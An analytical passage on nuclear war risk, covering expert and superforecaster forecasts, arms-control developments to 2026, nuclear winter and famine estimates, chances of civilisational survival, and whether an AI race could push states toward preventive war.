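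### The 5% and 1% forecasts

The Carnegie Endowment's participants started from a crisis that had already turned violent. In 2024, Williams and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters the broader question of how likely nuclear weapons are to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045.

| | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
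| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| 401 members of the public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

People with high forecasts cited tension between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the decline of arms control. Those with low forecasts cited the decades without nuclear use and leaders' strong reasons to avoid a war that would destroy their own countries. Some of them added that killing 10 million people would probably take a large nuclear exchange aimed at cities.

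It isn't obvious which group to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions settled within one to six months, and nobody has shown that they are as good at forecasting an unprecedented event over 20 years. They did at least understand what the experts thought. When Williams and colleagues asked everyone to guess the experts' median forecast of a catastrophe, the superforecasters guessed more accurately than the experts did. The third of experts who guessed least accurately gave a median forecast of 25% themselves, five times the median for all experts.

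The experts also weren't a balanced sample of people with relevant knowledge. Very few came from East Asia or Eastern Europe, so people with direct experience of Russia, China and the two Koreas had little influence on the result. Most worked at universities and think tanks, and only a minority had been in government.

### What a clash would do to the forecasts

Williams and colleagues also asked about events that might happen before 2030, and how each would change people's forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. In each cell below, the experts' median comes first and the superforecasters' second. "Fighting" means more than 500 deaths in a year.

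| Event before 2030 | Chance of the event | Forecast of catastrophe multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting between Russia and the United States | 5% / 1.8% | 3.1 / 2.8 |
| Fighting between Russia and another NATO member | 10% / 5.5% | 3 / 1.9 |
| Fighting between China and the United States | 10% / 6% | 1.8 / 2 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% / 19% | 2.3 / 1.9 |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan | 20% / 6.5% | 1.4 / 1 |
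| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% / 30% | 1.5 / 1.2 |
| Deliberate nuclear attack by anyone | 1% / 0.5% | 4 / 6.7 |

If Russian and American forces fought, the experts' forecast would rise from 5% to about 15%, and the superforecasters' from 1% to about 3%. If someone deliberately used a nuclear weapon, not counting harmless tests, the forecasts would rise to about 20% and 7%. So even after a nuclear attack, the typical respondent thought the war would probably stop short of 10 million deaths, which fits the optimism in the Carnegie workshops.

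If the two clashes are independent, the experts' forecasts in the table imply about a 14% chance that the United States fights Russia or China before 2030, and the superforecasters' imply about 8%. Clare's constant-risk rate of 2% a year implies about 11% over the same period, and his durable-peace rate of 0.4% implies about 2%. Both groups seem closer to the constant-risk view, though the forecasts use a threshold of 500 deaths, which is a lower bar than a war.

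Taiwan matters more to the experts' total than direct fighting between Russia and the United States, because they think an invasion is five times more likely. An invasion would raise their forecast from 5% to about 11.5%. If there is a 25% chance of that, the forecast without an invasion must be about 2.8%:

0.25 × 11.5% + 0.75 × 2.8% ≈ 5%

The same calculation for fighting between Russia and the United States gives 4.5%, so knowing it won't happen before 2030 would barely change the total.

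But experts also thought that a conflict between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause of a catastrophe, and typically gave one between China and the United States only a 10–15% chance of being the cause. That is hard to reconcile with Taiwan accounting for over two-fifths of the risk. The question asked how an invasion would change their forecast, not what the invasion itself would cause, so perhaps they saw it as a sign of a more dangerous world in general. The inconsistency may also be due to chance, since only 36 experts and 11 superforecasters gave usable answers about the effect of an invasion.

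A bigger inconsistency appears when the steps are multiplied. Experts gave a 1% chance of a deliberate nuclear attack before 2030, 1.3% for a launch by a state that wrongly believed it was under attack, and 1% for an accidental detonation. If those rates held until 2045, the chances would grow to about 3.6%, 4.7% and 3.6%. After each event, the median expert's forecast of a catastrophe would be about 20%, 15% and 5%. Multiplying and adding gives:

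3.6% × 20% + 4.7% × 15% + 3.6% × 5% ≈ 1.6%

That is a third of the 5% they gave when asked directly. For superforecasters, the same calculation gives just over 0.1%, compared with their direct answer of 1%. Multiplying the medians of separate questions doesn't have to reproduce the median direct answer, and people may expect the danger to grow after 2030. Still, the gap suggests that many respondents did not base their direct forecast on the probabilities of the steps that would lead to it. Either their direct forecasts are too high given their other answers, or they underestimate how likely someone is to use a nuclear weapon at all.

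Several events that worry specialists left the median forecast unchanged, including a North Korean nuclear test, an accidental detonation and missile submarines becoming easier to detect. About 15% of respondents thought an accidental detonation would reduce the danger by frightening governments into acting.

### Earlier surveys

Specialists have made forecasts like these since the end of the Cold War. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers behind the 2024 survey, asked a small group of nuclear experts in 1997. The American senator Richard Lugar surveyed 79 security specialists in 2005, and the Project for Study of the 21st Century, a think tank, polled 50 in 2015. The 2022 forecasting tournament included 12 specialists in catastrophic risks and 88 superforecasters. A forecast of P over n years converts to a yearly rate of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n):

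| Survey | Event | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock, 1997 | Any use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| Lugar, 2005 | A nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| Think-tank poll, 2015 | A nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years | 5% | 0.2% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | A tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 4% | 0.05% |
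| Experts, 2024 | 10 million killed by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

(Williams and colleagues also give the 2015 median as 6.8% by 2030, which works out at 0.45% a year.)

Lugar's respondents gave the highest rate, and no nuclear attack followed in the next ten years. That doesn't show they were wrong, because a 20% forecast implies an 80% chance of no attack. The rates for any nuclear use are higher than the rates for a catastrophe, as they should be.

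The two superforecaster rows are harder to explain. Nuclear weapons should be much less likely to kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, than to kill 10 million, yet both groups gave about 0.05% a year. The two estimates could be consistent only if almost every nuclear war that killed 10 million people went on to kill 800 million. The forecasters in 2022 answered within months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when the danger may have felt closer. People asked for the probability of something terrible and unlikely may also settle on a small round number without thinking hard about the threshold. If so, neither figure is strong evidence of how likely its particular event is.

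Despite these problems, the yearly rates for a catastrophe all lie between 0.05% and 0.45%, a much narrower range than Carnegie's participants gave for a single crisis. This is partly because medians don't show the extremes. Even the middle half of the experts' answers in 2024 covered an eighteenfold range.

### Six policies

Williams and colleagues then asked how much six policies would reduce the risk, and how likely governments were to adopt each one if they had to decide within about three years. Experts' medians again come first:

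| Policy | Cut in risk | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| A secure crisis hotline linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% / 15% | 15% / 10% |
| Reviews by every nuclear-armed state of how it could launch by mistake | 20% / 10% | 15% / 7% |
| Joint rules on AI in nuclear command systems | 20% / 7% | 20% / 9% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the nuclear test ban treaty | 10% / 5% | 6.5% / 5% |
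| The US president loses sole authority to order a launch | 10% / 3% | 10% / 4% |
| A treaty ending production of material for bombs | 9% / 3% | 5% / 5% |
| All six together | 50% / 42% | Not asked |

If the six policies worked independently, the experts' figures for each would combine to a cut of about 65%. The experts answered 50%, which implies they expect some overlap. That is sensible, since a hotline and a review of false alarms would both help prevent a mistaken launch.

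Both groups favoured the hotline most, and many respondents cited the Cuban Missile Crisis as a reason. Sceptics said that some governments have ignored the hotlines they already have, that an enemy could use one to mislead, and that a hotline would not resolve the quarrels that cause crises. Ending the president's sole authority was the most disputed policy. About a tenth of respondents thought it would increase the danger by slowing an American response and making deterrence less credible.

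Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their list favoured restraint over stronger arsenals, which some specialists think would prevent war more effectively. The estimates are also hard to check, because no one can compare the same decade with and without a measure such as a hotline. They are best read as a ranking of what specialists would try first.

### What has happened since 2024

Respondents gave these forecasts between March and August 2024, and arms control has weakened since. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) recounts that inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so the treaty had lost part of its value before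 it expired. Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Donald Trump did not take up the offer. He wanted a treaty that included China, which refused. The United States and Russia did agree to restore high-level military contact, which had lapsed in 2021.

Talks on a replacement had not started by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman complained that they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

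In the 2024 survey, the 25 experts who considered a successor to New START thought it had a 20% chance of happening and would cut the risk by 20%. Because they already thought a successor unlikely, ruling one out would raise a 5% forecast only to about 5.2%. Summits between rivals did not change the median forecast. Roughly, these figures suggest that neither the end of the treaty nor the Shenzhen declaration changes the odds much. But the calculation covers only a treaty's direct effect, and a treaty's failure may also be a sign of worsening relations.

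The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 has stayed conventional, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war can't show whether two nuclear powers would have kept the fighting limited. Sentinel, a forecasting group, reported Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. The strikes may have set back Iran's ability to build a bomb while giving it a stronger reason to want one, so they could raise or lower the experts' 25% forecast that Iran will acquire nuclear weapons by 2030.

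The war also contributed to the failure of the five-yearly review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Delegates from 130 states ended four weeks of talks on 22 May without agreement. It was the third review in a row to fail, though the treaty remains in force. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran must never acquire nuclear weapons, while Iran objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Negotiators had already dropped a direct call for talks on replacing New START, as Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) notes.

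Newer surveys seem much gloomier than the one from 2024, but they measure something else. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in late 2025. More than 40% expected another world war, fought between great powers on several fronts, within ten years. Seventy per cent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force, up from 50% two years earlier.

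Those figures are shares of respondents who agreed with a statement, so they can't be read as probabilities. If every respondent had put the chance of a world war at 30%, almost nobody would have said they expected one. The rise over two years is better evidence, since it suggests that specialists have become more worried about Taiwan.

In the same survey, about 41% of respondents expected a world war by 2036, but 78.5% expected nobody to use nuclear weapons in a conflict in that time, according to the Slovak news site interez.sk's *450 „expertov" má predpoveď o roku 2036. Ich názor vás nepoteší*. Because these percentages add up to more than 100%, at least about a fifth of respondents must have expected the great powers to fight a world war without using nuclear weapons.

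In a United Nations survey of about 1,300 people, taken between February and April 2026, some 76% expected a large share of humanity to feel the effects of a large-scale war within seven years, and 36% expected it within one, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war*. But the war in Iran had sharply reduced shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, so respondents could have been thinking of its economic effects rather than a clash between nuclear powers.

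## How many people a full nuclear war would kill

If nuclear powers destroyed each other's cities, hunger could kill many more people than the bombs. Estimates of how many more differ by billions, depending mainly on how much soot the burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere and whether countries would keep selling each other food.

### Today's arsenals

About 12,512 nuclear warheads existed in 2023, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh, 5,889 of them Russian and 5,244 American. That is less than a fifth of the peak in 1986. (Counts of the peak range from about 64,000 to over 70,000, probably because some include retired warheads waiting for dismantling. The same difference may explain why some sources put today's total nearer 10,000.)

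A war would use only some of these. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review that the US Congress ordered, has 2,000 warheads in its largest scenario. Its committee thought a state would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. Half of the American and Russian warheads would be about 5,600, but New START let the two countries deploy only 3,100 between them. A war that used 5,600 would have to last long enough for crews to bring the rest out of storage.

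### Deaths from blast, fire and fallout

The best-known estimates of the death toll come from Xia and colleagues (2022), who model climate, crops and fisheries. In their largest scenario, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each hit cities in the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. The explosions kill 360 million people, or about 5% of the 6.7 billion in the countries studied, a larger share than the Second World War killed in six years.

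Fire could raise this figure. Governments have usually estimated deaths by working out the blast pressure at each distance and applying the death rate at that pressure in Hiroshima. For bombs of around a megaton, counting fire separately might give two to four times as many deaths. The increase should be smaller for 100-kiloton bombs, because their fires would cover less ground.

The amount of fallout depends on how high the bombs explode. A bomb that goes off near the ground sucks up debris, which falls downwind within about a day as highly radioactive dust. A bomb that explodes higher burns a city more effectively and produces much less fallout. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) recounts how research showed fallout to be limited in area, duration and strength, after many people in the 1950s had feared that it would drift around the world and kill everyone. It could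 still kill a great many people in the countries under attack. The National Academies' committee had no mandate to study fallout.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

Nuclear winter is a period of global cooling and crop failure caused by soot from burning cities. It would develop in five steps:

1. The heat of the explosions sets cities alight, and the separate fires merge.
2. The fires carry soot upwards. Rain removes most of it within about a week if it stays in the lower atmosphere. In the stratosphere, which begins about 7 kilometres up at the poles and up to 20 at the equator, there is almost no rain and soot can stay for years.
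3. The soot absorbs sunlight. Land starts to cool within weeks and is coldest two or three years after the war.
4. Crops freeze, or ripen too slowly to harvest.
5. Governments ban food exports, and countries that depend on imports run out.

The National Academies found the greatest uncertainty in the first and last steps of this chain, the fires and how people and economies would respond. Errors also accumulate, because each step takes its inputs from the one before.

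### How much would burn

The mass of soot is the product of four numbers:

soot = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned

Suppose 100 bombs the size of Hiroshima's each burn 13 square kilometres, as that one did. If the cities contain 160 kilograms of fuel per square metre, and all of it burns and gives off 20 grams of soot per kilogram, the fires produce about 4.2 million tonnes of soot. With 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, they produce about 0.26 million tonnes. If that fuel also gives off only 7.7 grams of soot per kilogram, the total is 0.1 million tonnes, about a fortieth of the first estimate.

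Scientists have used inputs close to each of these. The figure of 20 grams per kilogram comes from research that supports nuclear winter, and the 7.7 from a review of burning buildings. The National Academies point out that 20 grams is about 40 times the typical figure for forest fires. But burning oil gives off 39 to 53 grams per kilogram, so a city with refineries and a lot of plastic might exceed the average for buildings.

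The amount of fuel also affects whether the fires merge into a firestorm, in which a single column of rising air draws in wind from every side and nearly everything burns. The usual criteria, based on the Second World War, include at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, light winds, and half the buildings burning at once. Hamburg had about 156 kilograms per square metre and Hiroshima about 39. American cities average 14 to 21, though their industrial districts have about 44.

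Figures for Asian cities are harder to use. Surveyors in Kanpur, in northern India, found about 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre of floor in homes. If five-storey buildings like these covered 40% of the ground, the city would have 60 kilograms of fuel per square metre of land, enough for a firestorm. With two-storey buildings it would have 24, which is too little. Concrete buildings might also collapse and bury their contents before the contents could burn.

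The National Academies' committee considers it unlikely that every bomb would start a mass fire, though many studies assume this. Nagasaki had no firestorm. Its fire covered about a quarter of the area of Hiroshima's, perhaps because hills shielded part of the city and there was less to burn.

### How high the soot would rise

Two teams have modelled the same war between India and Pakistan, in which each side explodes 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs over the other's cities. Mills and colleagues (2014) found that it would cause a nuclear winter. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, found that it would not. The meteorologist G. D. Hess set out their inputs side by side in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020):

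| | Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| City modelled | Dense cities in India and Pakistan | A suburb of Atlanta |
| Fuel per square metre | Above 40 kg | 1.4 kg near the explosion, 9.1 kg over the wider area |
| Soot | 5 million tonnes | 3.7 million tonnes |
| Starting height of the soot | 9 to 13.5 km | Mostly below 9 km |
| Effect on climate | Coldest surface temperatures in 1,000 years | Slight cooling for up to five years |

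The soot totals are similar because Reisner and colleagues had far less fuel but assumed that all the carbon in it became soot. That is 1,000 grams of soot per kilogram, 50 times the figure that supporters of the nuclear winter theory use. At 20 grams, their fires would have produced only about 0.07 million tonnes. So 3.7 million tonnes is a generous upper limit for a suburb like Atlanta's, but it isn't an upper limit for Karachi or Mumbai.

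The teams hardly disagree about what soot does once it is high in the atmosphere. When Reisner and colleagues simulated 5 million tonnes of soot at the height Mills and colleagues had assumed, they got similar cooling. But both teams used the same climate model, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate models would be.

The climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues, who had done much of the earlier work on nuclear winter, objected in 2019 that the suburb had too little fuel for a firestorm, that the simulated air was dry and stable, and that the simulation covered only 40 minutes of a fire that would last for hours. The second objection is strong, because water vapour releases heat as it condenses, which can lift a plume several kilometres higher. The National Academies show results in which smoke rises much less in dry air.

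Reisner and colleagues replied with two new simulations, one with 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre and one with about 720. The second produced a firestorm with winds of nearly 180 metres per second, but they concluded that fires like these would not put much soot into the stratosphere.

Real fires offer some evidence for both sides. Smoke from the Hamburg firestorm rose 9 to 12 kilometres, about as high as the stratosphere there. Over India and Pakistan the stratosphere begins at 16 to 19 kilometres, so the same plume would stop well below it. But soot that starts below the stratosphere can still reach it, because sunlight heats the soot, which warms the surrounding air, and the warm air carries the soot upwards. Smoke from the Australian wildfires climbed this way from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020. Those fires put no more than about 20,000 tonnes of soot into the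 stratosphere, so although they confirm that soot can rise this way, they don't show that burning cities would supply enough of it.

A third team, Wagman and colleagues (2020), tested both assumptions about fuel in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. They simulated individual fire plumes and then fed the soot into a climate model. With 160 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the world cooled by 1 to 1.5 °C, as ZME Science reported. With 10 kilograms, the soot stayed low, rain soon removed it and the climate hardly changed. This suggests that much of the dispute is about how much fuel the bombed cities contain, which surveyors could measure.

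There are reasons to be suspicious of both sides. Reisner and colleagues work at Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, and the agency that maintains the American arsenal helped pay for their study. Jehn (2026) points out in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* that the study's data and code are not easily available, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculations. Jehn adds that critics accuse Robock's group of making pessimistic assumptions, and that most later studies reuse the same few climate simulations.

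Reisner and colleagues seem to have shown that 100 small bombs wouldn't necessarily cause a nuclear winter, without ruling one out. Their result is also hard to apply to a war between the United States and Russia, which would involve far more bombs, most of them more powerful, in places where the stratosphere starts lower.

### How many people would starve

Xia and colleagues used the amount of soot from each war to estimate how many people would run out of food. The first three rows below describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes the war with 4,400 warheads. The final column gives the number of people without food by the end of the year after the war.

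| Soot, million tonnes | Warheads | Killed directly | Without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The scenario in the third row would probably require more warheads than India and Pakistan have. In 2023, all countries other than the United States and Russia had fewer than 1,400 warheads combined.

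Five million tonnes of soot would cool farmland by up to 1.5 °C and cut the calories from the main crops by 7% over the next few years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. 150 million tonnes would cool farmland by almost 15 °C and cut those calories by about 90%. For comparison, the world was about 5 °C colder than now during the last ice age.

Xia and colleagues estimated deaths from lost calories by assuming that all international trade in food stops and that people eat all stored food in the first year. Half the grain that normally feeds animals goes to people. Each country gives just enough food to survive to as many of its people as it can, and nothing to the rest. This case has the fewest deaths of those without trade.

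Much of the death toll in the smaller estimates comes from the end of trade. Even with normal harvests and no war, ending trade in 2010 would have left about 5% of people, or about 350 million, without enough food. The first row's figure is lower, at 255 million, because people in that scenario eat some of the animals' grain. With 47 million tonnes of soot, the world could still feed everyone if it shared food equally, wasted none and gave people all the grain now used as feed. Most of the 2.5 billion deaths in the 47-million-tonne scenario would therefore result from how people shared the remaining food.

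Countries probably wouldn't share food that well. Jehn notes that several governments restricted exports during the rice crisis of 2007–08, a far smaller shock. But trade is unlikely to stop completely, since some countries would have food to sell and others would be desperate to buy it.

After the largest war, sharing food would not be enough, because global supplies would fall by more than 70% even if households wasted nothing. Jehn describes research suggesting that continued trade and rapid adaptation could still prevent many or even all of the famine deaths. People would move cold-tolerant crops towards the equator, farm seaweed, and grow protein from microbes in industrial tanks. This is physically possible, but it would require countries to cooperate on a huge scale just after a nuclear war. Much of the research comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which exists to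 promote such foods and whose staff helped with Jehn's review.

Other omissions make the estimates too low. Xia and colleagues did not count the loss of fuel, fertiliser or farm machinery, or damage to crops from stronger ultraviolet light. Another study that Jehn cites found that losing fertiliser, pesticides and similar supplies could cut harvests by up to 70%, and part of that loss would add to the losses from cooling. Nobody has yet tested how crops grow in light as dim as a nuclear winter's, although trials have begun in Pennsylvania.

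If the estimate of 150 million tonnes is ten times too high, a war between the United States and Russia would produce close to the amount of soot in the second row of the table, and over 900 million people would be short of food if trade stopped. If the estimate is 40 times too high, there would be less soot than in the first row, and the bombs could well kill more people than the famine.

### The latest assessments

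The National Academies' committee, whose study Congress requested in 2021, did not say whether a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter. It did no modelling and gave no death toll or temperature for any of its scenarios. Its main recommendation was that several groups run their models on the same set of war scenarios, as climate scientists already do for global warming. A review probably could not have settled the question, because nobody has good data on how much fuel cities contain.

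In December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel to produce the next major assessment of how nuclear war would affect climate, health, farming and the world economy, including the effects of radiation. Its report is due in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office. The last UN study of this breadth dates from 1988, according to the UN's *Secretary-General Appoints independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Some 144 states voted for the new study, while Britain, France and Russia, all nuclear powers, voted against, according to the campaign group UNA-UK.

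The panel has not published any findings yet. At a meeting in June 2026, speakers said that cooling in some of the larger scenarios would exceed that of the last ice age. They also described damage to fish stocks that would make it harder to replace lost crops. *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), an account by the scientists' disarmament group Pugwash, also reports concern about supply chains. The climate results are in line with earlier modelling, so they don't resolve the argument over soot.

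### Whether civilisation would survive

Without a nuclear winter, a war between the United States and Russia would ruin the countries under attack. Scouras doubts that the United States could keep functioning as a constitutional republic after even a fairly limited nuclear attack. Most of Africa, Latin America and South Asia would escape the bombs but lose many of their suppliers and customers. Such a war would be the worst disaster in history, but organised society would not necessarily fail across most of the world.

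Civilisation might also survive a war that put 16 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. Russia would then have 56% less food than normal and China 41% less, but India and the United States would lose less than 1% if people ate half of the grain normally fed to livestock. These figures ignore the damage from the bombs, so the American figure would not hold in a war against Russia. Large countries in warm regions could probably keep their governments running.

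With 150 million tonnes of soot, most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people. India, one of the less affected nuclear powers, would have 65% less food. Few governments could keep order through such losses, so this war would very probably end civilisation. The argument that existing weapons can end civilisation therefore depends on a war producing an amount of soot near the top of the estimates, or on effects the food models leave out, such as the loss of electricity and fuel.

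Australia and New Zealand would have the best chance of surviving. Wheat would supply almost half of Australia's calories if trade stopped, and Xia and colleagues found that the cooler weather would reduce the country's wheat harvest only slightly or even increase it. New Zealand would also lose less food than most countries. Refugees might arrive in both, however. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* considers how New Zealand could feed itself if it lost all trade, including with Australia.

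Both countries would have problems besides food, because they import fuel and medicines from suppliers that might no longer exist. In much of the Northern Hemisphere, the ground would freeze deeply enough to disrupt drinking water supplies, according to a study Jehn cites. But the most severe cooling would pass within about a decade, and survivors would still have farmland, metals, books and many working machines. Recovery would be much easier if one or two industrial countries survived than if scattered villages had to start again. Scouras thinks a nuclear war could set civilisation back centuries, but no one has studied recovery well enough to say whether that is too pessimistic.

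### Why 45% became 2%

Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 45% chance that more than 4 billion people would die if at least 1,000 nuclear weapons exploded. On a similar question, they gave a 2% chance that such a war would cause human extinction.

The two answers are more compatible than they seem. Even in the worst scenario Xia and colleagues modelled, about 1.4 billion people have enough to eat, so someone who fully accepted their result would expect more than 4 billion deaths but not extinction. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also thought nuclear war was much more likely to cause mass death than extinction.

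The 45% looks too high. Clare thought so too, partly because few people had made a forecast. In Xia and colleagues' scenarios, 500 warheads on cities leave 2.5 billion people without food, and 4,400 leave 5.3 billion. If a war had only 1,000 explosions, nearly all of them would probably have to hit cities to kill 4 billion people, but many warheads would be aimed at missile silos and military bases. The fires would also have to lift enough soot, and the world would have to fail to adapt. Even if nearly all the explosions were certain to hit cities, these last two conditions would each need about a two in three chance for the overall chance to be 45%. That is defensible for the failure to adapt, but seems too high for the soot, given how little anyone knows about the fuel in modern cities.

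The 2% chance of extinction is harder to defend than it looks, because together the forecasts imply that about one in 22 wars that killed more than 4 billion people would go on to kill everyone. The famine would have to kill even Australian wheat farmers and people on remote islands who live by fishing. Scouras goes further, and says there is "no credible scenario" in which nobody survives to repopulate the Earth. He points out that scientists once feared that a bomb might cause extinction by igniting the atmosphere, then that fallout might, and later that damage to the ozone layer might. Each fear faded once researchers understood the danger better.

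That record is a reason for doubt, but not a conclusive one, because nuclear winter is the one mechanism on the list that researchers have not finished checking. Climate simulations usually stop after 15 or 20 years, and almost nobody has studied what a nuclear winter would do to ecosystems. Some forecasters may also have included the chance that a second disaster, such as a pandemic, would kill the weakened survivors. The 2% estimate is probably too high for the chance that the bombs, cold and hunger alone would kill everyone.

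## Whether AI gives states new reasons to strike first

Nuclear war can end civilisation, and AI could make it more likely without adding any new weapons. A government that expects a rival's AI to leave it helpless might decide to fight while it still has a chance of winning. In a crisis, leaders who think AI has exposed their nuclear weapons to attack might launch them before a rival can destroy them. Both dangers depend on what leaders believe AI can do, even if those beliefs are wrong.

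### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys things both sides want, so two clear-headed governments should usually prefer a deal. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons they might fail to reach one. Each side has secrets about its strength and a motive to bluff, and neither can be sure the other will keep its word later. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025), Oscar Delaney argues that both problems raise the risk of war as one state nears superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. He worries more about broken promises, which political scientists call the commitment problem.

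Suppose two states, a leader in AI and a follower, dispute something worth 100 points to each, and each would lose 15 points by going to war. Today each has a 50% chance of winning. Next year the leader's chance will rise to 95% because of its AI.

1. If the follower fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 35 points.
2. If the leader fights next year, it can expect 0.95 × 100 − 15 = 80 points. It will accept nothing less by then, so the follower can get at most 20.
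3. The leader could promise today to let the follower have 40 points next year. Both would do better than by fighting now, but the leader will have no reason to keep the promise once it can get 80.

The follower therefore fights for 35 points instead of waiting for 20, though both sides would have preferred the promised deal. (The example assumes that nearly all the value lies in later years, so the leader can't pay the follower off in advance.) In general, the follower has a reason to attack when:

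(rise in the leader's chance of winning) × (value at stake) > combined cost of war

Here the left side is 45 and the right side is 30. The speed of the change is crucial. 80,000 Hours also sees a commitment problem in China's economic growth, but if that growth shifts the odds by one point a year, no single year's change comes close to 30, and the two countries can adjust their bargain as they go. AI, however, might produce decades' worth of change in a year or two.

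Nuclear weapons weaken the motive to strike first by making war more destructive. If a war did 25 points of damage to each side, the combined damage would be 50 and the follower would wait. But suppose the leader's AI could also protect it from nuclear retaliation. A war next year would then do almost no damage to the leader, and it could demand 95 points. That would leave the follower with 5 points, less than the 25 it could expect from fighting now, so it would fight. Only the prospect of more than 45 points of damage to itself would still deter it.

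Doubt about whether AI will give the leader a decisive lead also helps to keep the peace. Suppose the follower in the original example expects an even split of 50 points if that lead never appears. It then does better by waiting unless it thinks the lead is more than 50% likely.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure a rival in this position. The rival may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy the rival's independence. If the rival gives each claim a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all three are true is about 34%, and reassurance would only have to keep that estimate below the 50% threshold.

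Reassuring the rival is much harder if it is sure that the lead is coming. In the example, a promise of 35 points is believable only if the penalty to the leader for breaking it is more than 15 points. A government that breaks its word mainly loses reputation, and a state that dominates the world needs its reputation less. Patell and Guest add that leaders change, and that the prospect of enormous power may change what they want. AI might eventually help states make binding commitments or check that others are keeping theirs, but that does little good if the dangerous period comes first.

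### Whether a government would really attack

States have started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might fail to stop the rival's programme. China and the United States also both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking a nuclear war over apparently harmless computing.

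But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They also worry about Taiwan, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and the United States and China might fight over it even without AI.

The argument that striking first over AI is science fiction seems to be losing force. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told officials to set up a channel for further talks. In August, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, urged American policymakers to rehearse when and how they might try to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military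 Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), describes the report as suggesting military strikes. Data centres are already military targets. In March, Iran bombed Amazon facilities in two countries.

But CNAS argues that a state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, which might take a long time or fail. A slower or smaller advantage would give rivals less reason to start a war. It also says that China's AI researchers are less focused on AGI than Silicon Valley is.

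The history of nuclear weapons offers the closest comparison. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that people called for preventive strikes early in the nuclear age, yet the United States let the Soviet Union build a bomb. The United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, but Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Even in that case, Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reported in 2026 that efforts to destroy the facilities had not yet succeeded. This record suggests a nuclear-armed country's AI programme would be fairly safe from open attack, as long as its enemies still feared its retaliation.

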